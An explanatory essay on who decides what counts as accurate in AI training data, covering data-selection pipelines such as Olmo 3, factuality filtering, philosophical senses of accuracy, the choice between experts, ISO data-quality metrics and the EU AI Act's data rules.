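# Who decides what counts as accurate in AI training data

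## Where a training corpus comes from and who makes choices about it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, its training corpus. Most of what a model can state about the world without looking it up comes from this corpus. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have therefore written rules that the text in it should be accurate, true, objective or of high quality. Depending on the rule, a regulator, an engineer setting a threshold, a contractor rating examples, or another computer program may decide whether a particular document meets that standard.

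Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a corpus that can run to trillions of words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this as learning the distribution of language, and say that such a corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Post-training then uses much smaller sets of examples and ratings to shape how the model answers. When developers have checked individual facts at all, they have mostly done so in post-training.

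### One web page on its way into a model

Developers seldom publish the details of how they choose training data. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* that a few organisations hold the knowledge of good practice, and many of them do not share it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give document counts for nearly every step. We can therefore use their pipeline to follow a hypothetical page from a local history website that gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge.

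The page first has to be in Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. According to Albalak and colleagues, the archive held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by three to five billion a month. The archive's operators decide what to crawl, and the site's owner can ask crawlers to keep out. Neither has any reason to check what the page says about the bridge. The Olmo team used 104 snapshots of the archive, containing 252.6 billion documents in all.

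The team next used a blocklist to drop the addresses of spam and adult sites, then applied simple rules to drop pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Whoever maintains the blocklist has power over what gets left out, and that may not be the developer. For example, the Portuguese-language project behind *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used a public list from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

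A small program then guesses the language of each page, and the Olmo team kept only English. The developer picks the score a page must reach to be kept. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.99 across well-known corpora, though these are for different detection programs whose scores are not directly comparable. It also reports that language detection can drop English pages from some parts of the world, partly because the programs treat each page as having only one language. A bilingual page about the bridge is therefore more likely to be dropped than a monolingual one, whatever year it gives. After the blocklist, the rules and the language filter, 38.8 billion documents remained.

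Removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. This step is standard. *CORTEX* (2026) compares four widely used web pipelines, and all of them remove duplicates. Among near-identical pages, the Olmo team kept the one with the latest crawl date, regardless of which was accurate. If the site's owner had since corrected the year, the correction would probably survive, unless another site had copied the old version more recently, in which case the error would remain.

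The Olmo 3 team then sorted pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality. Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as a utility function, which gives each document a number, plus a selection mechanism, which turns the number into a decision to drop, keep or repeat the document. They call "high-quality" data a "quite ambiguous" target. For Olmo 3, the developers chose a reference corpus of chats, instructions and plain-language explanations, and the number came from a small classifier that learned to tell this corpus from ordinary web text. Two pages that are identical except that one has a year wrong should score almost the same, since they differ by only a digit or two.

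The last step is to weight the sources and topics, and correct answers have some indirect influence on it. The team trained many small models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the reference answers to a set of test questions, and calculated the mixture that should do best on average. The people who write the tests therefore have some influence over how much law, sport or politics a model is trained on, but not over individual pages. In the final mixture, web pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process), academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. About one in eighty of the original web documents were included.

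If the corpus includes the bridge page, the model is trained to predict its wrong year along with the rest of the text. Post-training could in principle correct this. At this stage, annotators, who may be people or models, write and rate answers under written instructions, and some developers check facts. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a method that splits text into claims and counts a claim as factual if a trusted "gold" document supports it. The program that judged support matched human labels on about 83% of the biographical claims used to test it. But an annotator will catch the wrong year only if someone asks about the bridge.

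### Why developers judged pages and not claims

The reason is scale. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 figure that more than 400 fact-checking organisations together complete about 110,000 checks a year. At that rate, checking one claim on each web page in Olmo 3's final mixture would take over 28,000 years.

Computers are faster, but even asking a model a much easier question about every page takes a lot of computing time. Yandex, the Russian search company, wanted to find pages rich in useful facts. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, the Alice AI Team (2026) estimated that running its better classifier, a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), over the whole corpus would take more than 200,000 hours of processor time. The team therefore used filters that needed less computation first, and ran the large classifier on only about 5% of the corpus. The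 classifier looked for useful facts but did not verify them.

Developers have used features that are easy to check, such as a page's source, topic and style, as stand-ins for accuracy. Selecting pages this way loses good material as well as bad. When the Alice AI Team looked up web pages that helped to answer its own test questions, it found that 41% had never entered the raw collection and that its filters had removed another 24%.

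Since 2025, several groups have used models to rewrite or generate training text, rather than only sort it. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding model-rewritten pages to the corpus of a seven-billion-parameter model raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%. The paper acknowledges that the rewriting model may invent things, and a better test score does not establish that the rewritten pages are more accurate than the originals. *AFCS* (2026) instead describes choosing a list of short, separate facts and then generating training text from it, so a person could at least inspect the list.

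Others check for accuracy, usually within a narrow field. The Alice AI Team, for example, verified the citations in its generated legal text and removed incorrect references and acts no longer in force. Law is well suited to this kind of checking because there is an official text to compare against.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta describe a broader attempt in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They cut documents into passages and had a finished model judge possible continuations for quality, safety and factuality while a smaller model trained. In some runs the finished model also rewrote the passages. They report a 36.2% relative improvement in factuality over ordinary pretraining for a model of 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They instructed the judge to treat the original human text as "assumed accurate ground truth". The procedure can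 therefore catch a model drifting from its source, but not an error in the source itself. On the bridge page, it would mark the correct year as a mistake.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can find errors without being given the right answers, by looking for statements in English Wikipedia that contradict each other. Their system flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of those, so they estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with another. On a harder test set, the best fully automatic system ranked a contradictory fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would likely do better. Even a perfect system would show only that two statements conflict, and someone would still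 have to check the original sources to learn which is wrong.

### Three questions about truth

People arguing about whether training data is accurate often switch between three questions: whether a given sentence in the corpus is true, whether the corpus as a whole represents the world well, and whether the trained model answers truthfully. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others.

Nearly every sentence in a novel is false if read as a report, yet a model learns from it how people talk and what happens in the book. One of Yandex's tests of factual knowledge includes a question about which magical object the eldest Peverell brother receives, and the correct answer is the fictional Elder Wand. To help its model learn when Saint Petersburg was founded, the Alice AI Team generated a scene in which an invented riverboat guide tells tourists the correct date.

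A transcript can be accurate even when the testimony it records is false. The training corpus described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) includes 39 million tokens of proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Some witnesses presumably lied, but deleting their lies would make the trial record inaccurate.

Including false text in a corpus may also have a technical benefit. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model predicts text better if it registers whether the current passage is reliable. In their simplified setting, a passage is truthful with probability ρ and otherwise filled with random answers. Recognizing the type of passage lowers the model's prediction error by H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ).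 This gain is largest when half the passages are false, and it vanishes when all are true. The signal in real text looks weak. In annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict, but these were only 0.09% of pairs. The labels are also a loose proxy for false claims, because they mark events that an article presents as not having happened. A very simple version of the model also separated true from false after seeing only true sequences, so falsehoods are not strictly necessary.

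*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for toxic language. Adding posts from the forum 4chan made a model more toxic at first but then easier to steer away from toxicity. Whether the same holds for falsehood is an open question.

The outdated textbook is the most awkward case for anyone who wants only true sentences. Luo and colleagues built their corpus entirely from texts of 1700 to 1913, because historians and social scientists want a model without hindsight. A physics book from 1890 is wrong about the atom, but it belongs in the training data for such a model. The team deleted library ownership stamps and other modern additions, even though many were true, because they would leak later knowledge into the model. An old textbook is also useful in an ordinary corpus as evidence of what people once believed, though it helps to keep the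 date attached.

A corpus can also represent the world badly even if every sentence in it is true. Legal pages in Yandex's web data leaned towards criminal and international law, while users mostly asked practical questions, including about administrative law. Given an article number, the model reproduced the right Russian provision only 6% of the time. Relevant pages were scarce, which could explain these problems even if all the pages were accurate.

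Nor does a true corpus produce a truthful model. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even on error-free data. Their bound is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is how often the same model, used as a classifier, fails to separate valid statements from random errors. The ratio |V|/|E| compares the number of valid statements with the number of possible errors, and δ measures poor calibration. Both are small in the cases that matter most. A birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern helps a model that has not met the date. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, the authors expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training can reduce such errors, but in the authors' view they persist because most tests give no credit for "I don't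 know" and so reward guessing.

A model can also be somewhat more accurate than its corpus. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed a single false rule, the preference generally disappeared. These were toy models trained on school mathematics, so the result may not carry over to politics or history. It suggests that scattered mistakes are less of a concern than false claims that agree with each other. There is separate evidence that state-coordinated media in a corpus shifts a model's answers. More training does not reliably help. *Generalization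 Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models switch back and forth during pretraining between tracking what is true and tracking what merely sounds true.

### Criterion, reference record and adjudicator

Any rule about accuracy in training data needs three parts before anyone can apply it. The criterion is the stated standard, such as "accurate" or "free of errors". The reference record is whatever the checker treats as correct, such as a register, an encyclopedia or an official position. The adjudicator is the person, body or program that decides whether a text passes. In the Meta experiment, the criterion was the absence of factual inaccuracies, the reference record was the original human text, and the adjudicator was a language model. Other cases above have the same three parts.

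| Case | Criterion | Reference record | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality scoring, Ettinger and colleagues | High quality | Chats, instructions and explanations | A small classifier |
| Claim filtering, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* | Factual | A gold document | A model that judges support |
| Wikipedia check, Semnani and colleagues | No contradiction | The rest of Wikipedia | A model, then people |
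| Post-training answers, Luo and colleagues | No vocabulary from outside the source | A pre-1913 passage and a short list of function words | A matching program |

A developer can keep a rule that training text must be "accurate" and still admit different text by replacing the encyclopedia used as a reference with a government register, or by having a different model make the decision. If the rule states only the criterion, whoever runs the pipeline chooses the reference and who or what makes the decision.

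## What it can mean to call training data accurate

Whoever chooses the reference record also has to decide what "accurate" means, because people use the word in at least five senses and a sentence can be accurate in one but not another.

### Five senses of the word

In the most familiar sense, a sentence is accurate if it agrees with the facts, an idea philosophers call the correspondence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* quotes Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, on which a belief "is true when there is a corresponding fact". Philosophers still argue about what facts are, and Kirkham (1998), in *The common essence of correspondence theories*, points out that someone can accept the theory and still think that facts depend on minds. People checking a corpus also need a way to find out what the facts are. If a sentence gives the year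 a bridge opened, nobody at the laboratory was there to see it, so they have to rely on something else as a guide.

That guide is often a reference record, and people then call a sentence accurate if it agrees with the record. A sentence agrees with a record that contains or implies it, and conflicts with a record that implies it is false. Many sentences do neither, because the record has nothing on the subject. If the county register has the same wrong year as the web page, the page is accurate in this sense. Because records change, a judgment of accuracy also needs a date.

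Others call training data accurate when it agrees with the opinion of experts or of people generally. A rule of this kind has to name the group, the date and the share of the group that must agree. Experts are hard to identify. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs in a field, far more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions in it. He distinguishes this from a reputation for expertise. A rule that relies on experts in this sense therefore depends on which beliefs are true, but the person applying it can usually see only reputations.

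A text can also be accurate as a copy. A transcript, quotation or scan is accurate if it matches its source word for word, and a summary or translation is accurate if it matches in content. A copy can be accurate even if its source is wrong, as with the false testimony in the Old Bailey proceedings.

The last sense of accuracy is adequacy for a stated purpose. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, define a scientific dataset as adequate in a given instance if using it would achieve the purpose, or very likely would. This depends on who uses the data and by what method. Suppose a rain gauge reads 35 mm, which is too low because wind blew some of the rain past it. The reading still correctly shows that more than 10 mm fell. If a year of such readings gives a total that is 8% too low, they are adequate for someone who needs the total to within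 10%, but not for someone who needs it to within 5%, unless that person also has wind records and a way to correct for the loss. The data still limit which purposes they can serve, so rain gauge readings will not reveal the mass of a distant asteroid.

Bokulich and Parker use "accuracy" only for closeness to a true value, much as ISO, the international standards body, does. They offer adequacy for purpose as a better test of data quality. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that adequacy can be a poor test when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use it, and illustrates this with research on microbes. Web text seems an extreme case of this separation. Whoever wrote the bridge page was not writing for a language model, and the model's developer does not know what its users will ask, so there is no single purpose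 for which a general-purpose corpus can be judged adequate.

### Five hard examples

Pluto's classification shows how a statement can be accurate in one sense but not in another. An encyclopedia from 2000 would have listed Pluto as a planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which names celestial bodies, voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto itself had not changed, but it did not meet the last condition. In the preamble to its resolution, the IAU (2006) wrote that recent discoveries had led it to "create a new definition".

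After the vote, scientists still disagreed about what counts as a planet. Pearson (2026) reports in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't* that 411 people voted on the definition, and that within five days more than 300 planetary scientists had signed a petition against it. Alan Stern, one of the critics, would count as a planet anything that is round under its own gravity and too small to be a star. His definition would give the Solar System over 100 planets, including our Moon.

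Two different unemployment rates for the same town can both be correct if they define unemployment differently. Suppose 600 adults have jobs, 30 are looking for one, and 20 want a job but have given up looking. If only the people looking count as unemployed, the rate is 30 out of 630, or 4.8%. If those who gave up count too, it is 50 out of 650, or 7.7%.

A map label that places Crimea in Russia reflects Russian control of the peninsula since the 2014 annexation, but Ukraine claims Crimea and most governments regard it as Ukrainian. A label that places Taiwan in the People's Republic of China reflects Beijing's claim to the island, which Beijing does not govern.

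Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's work in the 1980s led to the finding that a bacterium causes most of them.

| Text | The facts | A reference record | Opinion | Its source | A purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia from 2000: Pluto is a planet | True as people then used the word; false under the 2006 definition | Agrees with other books of 2000; conflicts with the IAU's list of eight | Agreed in 2000; experts now divided | Accurate if it matches the printed entry | Adequate for a history of astronomy, not for teaching the IAU's list |
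| Correct transcript of a false speech | The claim is false; it is true that the speaker made it | Agrees with the recording; conflicts with a correct record of the subject | Informed experts reject the claim but accept that the speaker made it | Accurate | Adequate for studying the speaker, not for learning about the subject |
| Map label: Crimea, Russia | True of who governs; contested as a statement of legal title | Agrees with Russian official maps; conflicts with Ukrainian ones | Most governments reject it | Accurate if it matches the original map | Adequate for learning who controls entry, not for stating Ukraine's legal claim |
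| Unemployment rate: 4.8% | True if only people looking for work count | Agrees with a register that counts the same way | Depends on which definition the group accepts | Accurate if it matches the published figure | Often adequate for spotting a rise, not for counting everyone who wants a job |
| Textbook from 1970: stress and acid cause most ulcers | False | Agrees with other textbooks of 1970; conflicts with current ones | Agreed in 1970; rejected now | Accurate if it matches the printed page | Adequate for a history of medicine, not for treating patients |

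Any of the five texts can count as a faithful copy, so a rule that checks only whether text was copied faithfully will let in almost anything. The rule is still useful when the text makes clear who is speaking. For example, "The minister said that crime had doubled" is true if the minister said it, even if crime had not doubled.

The unemployment figure can be useful for spotting a rise even if it leaves people out. Bokulich and Parker describe a similar case, in which a scientist wants to know whether the dinosaurs died out when an asteroid struck. A dating method that is wrong by several million years still works for this, as long as it is wrong by the same amount for both events. Similarly, the narrower rate will show a rise correctly if the number of people who have given up looking stays fairly steady. If many of the people looking for work give up, the rate will fall even if nobody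 has found a job.

### What people are disagreeing about

More evidence would help resolve only some of these disputes. To identify which ones, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests, in *Verbal Disputes*, banning the disputed word and asking whether the two sides can still state something they disagree about. If they can, at least part of the dispute is about the world; otherwise, it is probably about what the word means.

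The ulcer dispute is a disagreement about fact. Doctors could run trials to find out whether killing the bacterium would stop ulcers from coming back. More evidence can settle this kind of disagreement, if that evidence still exists. If every document about the bridge has burned, the bridge still opened in a particular year, but we may never learn which.

If we ban the word "planet", little remains of the dispute over Pluto, one of Chalmers's own examples, because both sides accept the same measurements of its orbit, mass and shape. Evidence can show how people use the word. For example, Pearson mentions a 2018 paper that found planetary scientists were still not using the IAU's definition. But a survey of usage cannot establish which definition they ought to use.

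Some people think evidence does bear on definitions. Mike Brown, who led the team that discovered Eris, a body more massive than Pluto, told Pearson that poor classifications lead scientists to ask the wrong questions. Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn't a planet for the same reason whales aren't fish*, argues that history helps to mark out natural categories, from species to minerals to planets. Chalmers also uses the whale, but to argue that the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who insists that whales are fish, may disagree with a biologist only about the word. If Brown and Wong are right, evidence can show which definitions help to explain things. Even then, people have to agree that the word is meant for explaining things, and a museum visitor and a planetary scientist may use "planet" for different purposes.

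Disputes over words can also have serious consequences. Chalmers gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples, since calling an act by either name may change how a community treats it. The dispute over how to label Crimea is similar, though only partly verbal. Without the label, both sides can agree about who governs Crimea, but they still disagree about whether the annexation was lawful. Evidence about how Russia carried it out bears on that question, but will not persuade people who disagree about which legal authority is final.

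Writers of training text can use a technique from Chalmers, who replaces a disputed term with two new ones, one for each meaning, and asks whether any disagreement remains. A page could give both unemployment rates with their definitions, or describe Crimea as governed by Russia and claimed by Ukraine. This will not always work. Chalmers allows that some basic words, perhaps including moral ones such as "good", may have no simpler substitutes, so avoiding them could hide a real disagreement.

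People who agree on every fact and definition may still disagree about which facts matter. One article on the imaginary town could report only the 4.8% rate, and another could lead with the 20 people who have given up looking for work. Every sentence in both could be true. Evidence can show which article gives readers a better idea of how many people want work, but only after someone decides that this is what readers should learn.

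People also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Two doctors in 1985 could have accepted the same results on ulcers and still disagreed about whether to rewrite the textbook. Later trials could end that argument by satisfying the more cautious doctor, without showing how cautious a doctor should be. That depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Choosing between experts

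Experts disagree, and most people who write or apply rules for training data are novices in nearly all the subjects a corpus covers, so leaving hard questions to experts still requires choosing which experts to trust. Goldman asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

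The arguments are hard to use because only an expert can check many of their premises. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence in the first expert's favor, but he warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. Credentials have a different weakness because, in his view, they are a form of agreement with the institutions that award them.

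Counting experts seems more objective, but Goldman shows that it can mislead. Let H be a claim, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that another does. The strength of their joint support for H is

[P(X | H) · P(Y | X, H)] / [P(X | not H) · P(Y | X, not H)]

If the second expert always repeats the first, both terms for Y equal 1 and cancel out, so the second opinion adds no evidence about H. The terms also cancel if the second expert repeats the first only 40% of the time, provided that this chance is the same whether H is true or false.

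For example, suppose each expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who is 50% confident in a claim should become 80% confident after learning that one expert believes it. Learning that a second expert agrees should raise this to 94% if that expert reached the view independently, but leave it at 80% if they only copied the first. Web text has the same problem. If a hundred sites each reword the same press release, all hundred versions may remain after duplicates are removed.

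Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, though he agrees that judging a view by how many people hold it is often a bad idea. The size of a leader's following does seem to give a novice some evidence about the leader if the followers chose that leader from many candidates for having often been right. It is much weaker evidence if they were born into the group or paid to join.

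An outsider can find out about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts they might consult share it too.

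Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Few people could work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust on questions that a novice cannot check.

Judging experts by their track records works well for astronomers and fairly well for doctors, since people can see whether their patients recover. It works badly for the label on Crimea, because no future event will show ordinary people who held legal title. Track records are therefore least useful for some of the questions where governments most want to choose the expert.

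### The realist reply

Realists have a good argument that accuracy in these examples is not just whatever the people in charge decide. They hold that facts do not depend on what anyone believes about them, so a question can have a correct answer even when people disagree about it. The bacterium was causing ulcers while the textbooks blamed stress, and doctors could discover that the old consensus was mistaken only because something other than consensus made it mistaken. Similarly, people can choose how to define unemployment, but the number then depends on how many people meet the definition.

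Realists can add that most text is about less contentious subjects. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to classify about a million English documents sampled from four pretraining datasets, including the main one for Olmo 3. On average, 5.4% of the documents leaned politically left or right. In two post-training datasets, the average was 2.46%.

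These figures support the realist only roughly, because they measure political leaning rather than whether claims are disputed. A left-leaning article may consist mostly of sentences that nobody disputes, while a plain list of countries that includes Taiwan would probably count as neutral. The classifier also missed some leaning documents. In a test on news articles, it failed to recognise 41% of left-leaning articles and 25% of right-leaning ones. The sample left out code and mathematics, and including them would presumably have lowered the share.

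Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.88) between the positions in the training documents and those the models expressed. This is a reason to think the political 5% could have an effect despite its small share, though it does not prove that the documents caused the models' positions. For the bridge and most of the other 95%, the harder problem is finding out the facts.

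## Accuracy in technical standards and European Union law

Banks, hospitals and governments had to find errors in their databases long before language models existed, and standards bodies have since extended these organisations' methods to AI training data. Two international bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), jointly publish the main standards, which are voluntary. In the European Union, however, a company that follows certain officially recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law they support, so a committee's definition of accuracy can have legal effects.

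### How ISO measures accuracy

ISO/IEC 25012, a standard from 2008, gives the general definition that data are accurate to the degree that they "correctly represent the true value of the intended attribute" in a specific context of use. According to *Accuracy*, a page on a website devoted to these standards, this includes syntactic accuracy, which is closeness to a set of values considered correct in form, and semantic accuracy, which is closeness to a set considered correct in meaning. A birth date of 31 February 1970 is syntactically wrong because no such day exists. If someone was born on 5 May 1970 and the record gives 3 May, the date is syntactically correct but semantically wrong.

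The "true value" in the definition is whatever is the case, but both aspects compare the data with values that someone considers correct, and the definition leaves open who that is. ISO does, however, distinguish truth from belief. Dataversity, a data management publication, lists a separate characteristic called credibility, the degree to which users regard data as "true and believable".

The ISO/IEC 5259 series adapts this work to machine learning. ISO (2008) had limited the older standard to data in a structured format, such as database tables. In part 2 of the new series, ISO (2024) also mentions documents, images and audio, and lists 23 characteristics of data quality, with accuracy first. Its measure of syntactic accuracy, labelled Acc-ML-1, is a ratio:

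X = A / B

where A is the number of data items with syntactically accurate values and B is the number of items that need to have them. A score of 1 means that every item passed. The semantic measure, Acc-ML-2, has the same form.

Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, argue that organisations hardly use ISO's data quality measures because ISO does not explain how to decide whether a value is accurate. They sorted the measures by what a user must supply. Counting blank cells requires only the data, but all four accuracy measures on their list also require clean reference data, settings chosen by an expert, or both. Assessing representativeness requires expert judgment, and they conclude that it cannot be automated.

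Specialists differ in how they apply the two aspects. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of software tools, describes checking values against an accepted list as a common test of semantic accuracy. Jung and colleagues use the same check for syntactic accuracy. Their use seems closer to the definition, since a wrong value can still be on the list.

They also tested their software on a table of 1,000 hospital records. It learned the accepted values from one part of the table and then scored another part that they had deliberately damaged. Typing errors in half the values lowered the syntactic score by 0.49. Swapping half the values for others from the same column lowered it by less than 0.01, because the swapped values were all on the list of accepted values. When a language model judged semantic accuracy, the swaps lowered its score by 0.57. They add that the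 original table may contain errors, which the software would have learned as correct.

### The same data with a different reference

Suppose a developer has 1,000 records, each with the name of a town and a label for the country it is in. Forty of the towns are in Crimea, and all forty are labeled Ukraine. Among the other 960 labels, four are misspelled and six name a real country but the wrong one.

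For syntactic accuracy, the developer checks the labels against a list of country names. Only the four misspellings fail, so the score is 996/1,000. For semantic accuracy, the developer compares each label with a gazetteer, an official directory of places. Ukraine's and Russia's gazetteers list the same countries for the 960 towns outside Crimea but different ones for the 40 inside it. A third gazetteer lists no country for those 40, and the developer decides not to count them.

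| Reference record | Accurate labels (A) | Labels counted (B) | Semantic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's gazetteer | 990 | 1,000 | 0.990 |
| Russia's gazetteer | 950 | 1,000 | 0.950 |
| Gazetteer with no entry for Crimea | 950 | 960 | 0.990 |

A customer who requires at least 0.98 would accept the data in the first and third cases and reject them in the second, although the labels are the same in all three. If the developer relabelled the forty towns as Russian, the data would pass against Russia's gazetteer and fail against Ukraine's. The syntactic score would stay at 0.996 in every case, because both countries are on the list.

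The third row shows that the denominator is a choice too. If the developer had counted the forty blanks as failures, the score would have been 0.950.

Developers often have good reasons to change the reference. If a developer replaces a 1990 gazetteer with a current one, labels reading "Czechoslovakia" no longer count as accurate, which is right if the data is meant to describe the present.

### Birth dates and histories

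The ratio suits birth dates because each person has only one, it fits in one field, and a civil register usually recorded it at the time. Two clerks checking the same dates against the same register should get the same score. Lenin, for example, was born on 10 April 1870 in the calendar Russia then used and on 22 April in the modern one, so the reference has to specify a calendar. A clerk can choose the calendar once and use it for every record.

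A history of how the First World War began is much harder to score. The scorer first has to decide what to count. If two of a page's 20 sentences contain an error, the page scores 0.90, but if the scorer splits the same page into 50 claims and finds two wrong, it scores 0.96. The scorer can check names and dates against documents, but no register lists the causes of a war, and historians who accept the same documents still disagree about how much blame each government deserves.

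The page could also score a perfect 1 while leaving out Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, because the formula counts only what the page says. ISO deals with omissions under completeness, which Jung and colleagues summarise as having values for all expected attributes. In a table of people, those might be a name, a birth date and an address, but for a history somebody would have to list everything a good account should contain, and historians would argue about that list as much as about the page.

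Some semantic errors are easier to find. *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (2024) notes that measuring accuracy requires a correct value to compare against, but that rules within the data can expose some errors without one. For example, if a page says a minister resigned before taking office, the page contains an error. As with the contradictions in Wikipedia, the rule does not show which date to fix.

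### What Article 10 requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, makes data quality a legal duty for some systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026, which requires the data sets that developers use for training, validation and testing to be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, all judged by the system's intended purpose. A short summary on the page, labelled as not legally binding, leaves out the qualification and says only that data must be "free of errors", a standard that hardly any large data set would meet.

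Because the rule refers to intended purpose, it is close to the idea of adequacy discussed by Bokulich and Parker. A company building a tool to rank job applicants needs correct employment dates, but a misspelled hobby probably does no harm. Where the purpose calls for it, Article 10 also requires the data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the tool will be used. A set of error-free French CVs could therefore be unsuitable for a tool meant for Finland.

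A less discussed paragraph of Article 10 bears more directly on the reference record, because it requires developers to follow suitable practices for stating their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For example, a tool that predicts reoffending might learn from police records of new arrests. Every arrest in the data could match the police file exactly, but the developer would still be assuming that an arrest is a good sign of an offence. That assumption will be wrong if police patrol some districts more than others. Article 10 requires developers to deal with the assumption but does not specify which record they should use instead.

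These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Others are AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The makers of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance, so the company usually chooses and applies the reference record itself, and a national authority may inspect the result later.

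None of this is in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is partly due to late technical standards.

### Why general-purpose models have a different rule

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single intended purpose for Article 10 to refer to, and it is not a high-risk system in itself. The Act therefore covers such models in a separate chapter.

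Article 10 can still matter indirectly. If a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, the tool is high-risk, and the data the company uses to train and test it must meet the article's standard. It is less clear how far this duty extends to the model's original pretraining corpus, which the company usually cannot inspect, let alone correct.

Article 53, which began to apply in August 2025, requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, following an official template. In the summary, they list their main data collections and the web domains from which they scraped the most material, covering the top 10% of domains for a big company. Most developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators, including where the data came from and how they selected it.

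This summary does not have to show that the text is true. A developer could list a website full of hoaxes and still comply with the disclosure rule. Readers would learn that the site was in the corpus, but not whether the developer kept a particular page that contains an error. Article 53 also does not require developers to exclude any specific source, although the EU restricts some Russian state media under its separate sanctions law. Disclosure is useful mainly to people who act on it, such as copyright holders looking for their own work or researchers looking for propaganda sites.

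In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a project called Zero Drafts, in which it writes an early version of a standard using public comments and passes it to standards bodies to develop. One of the topics is how to document AI datasets and models. Users can learn from such documentation which register a developer relied on, but someone still has to judge whether the register is reliable.

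NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 describes the accuracy of AI systems using an international definition, closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". In practice, most people checking data can only compare it with values accepted as being true.

### Who writes the European standard

The EU left the technical detail of Article 10 to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is drafting prEN 18284, a standard on the quality and governance of datasets. Work began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The standard will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and "correctness" for any data used with any AI technology.

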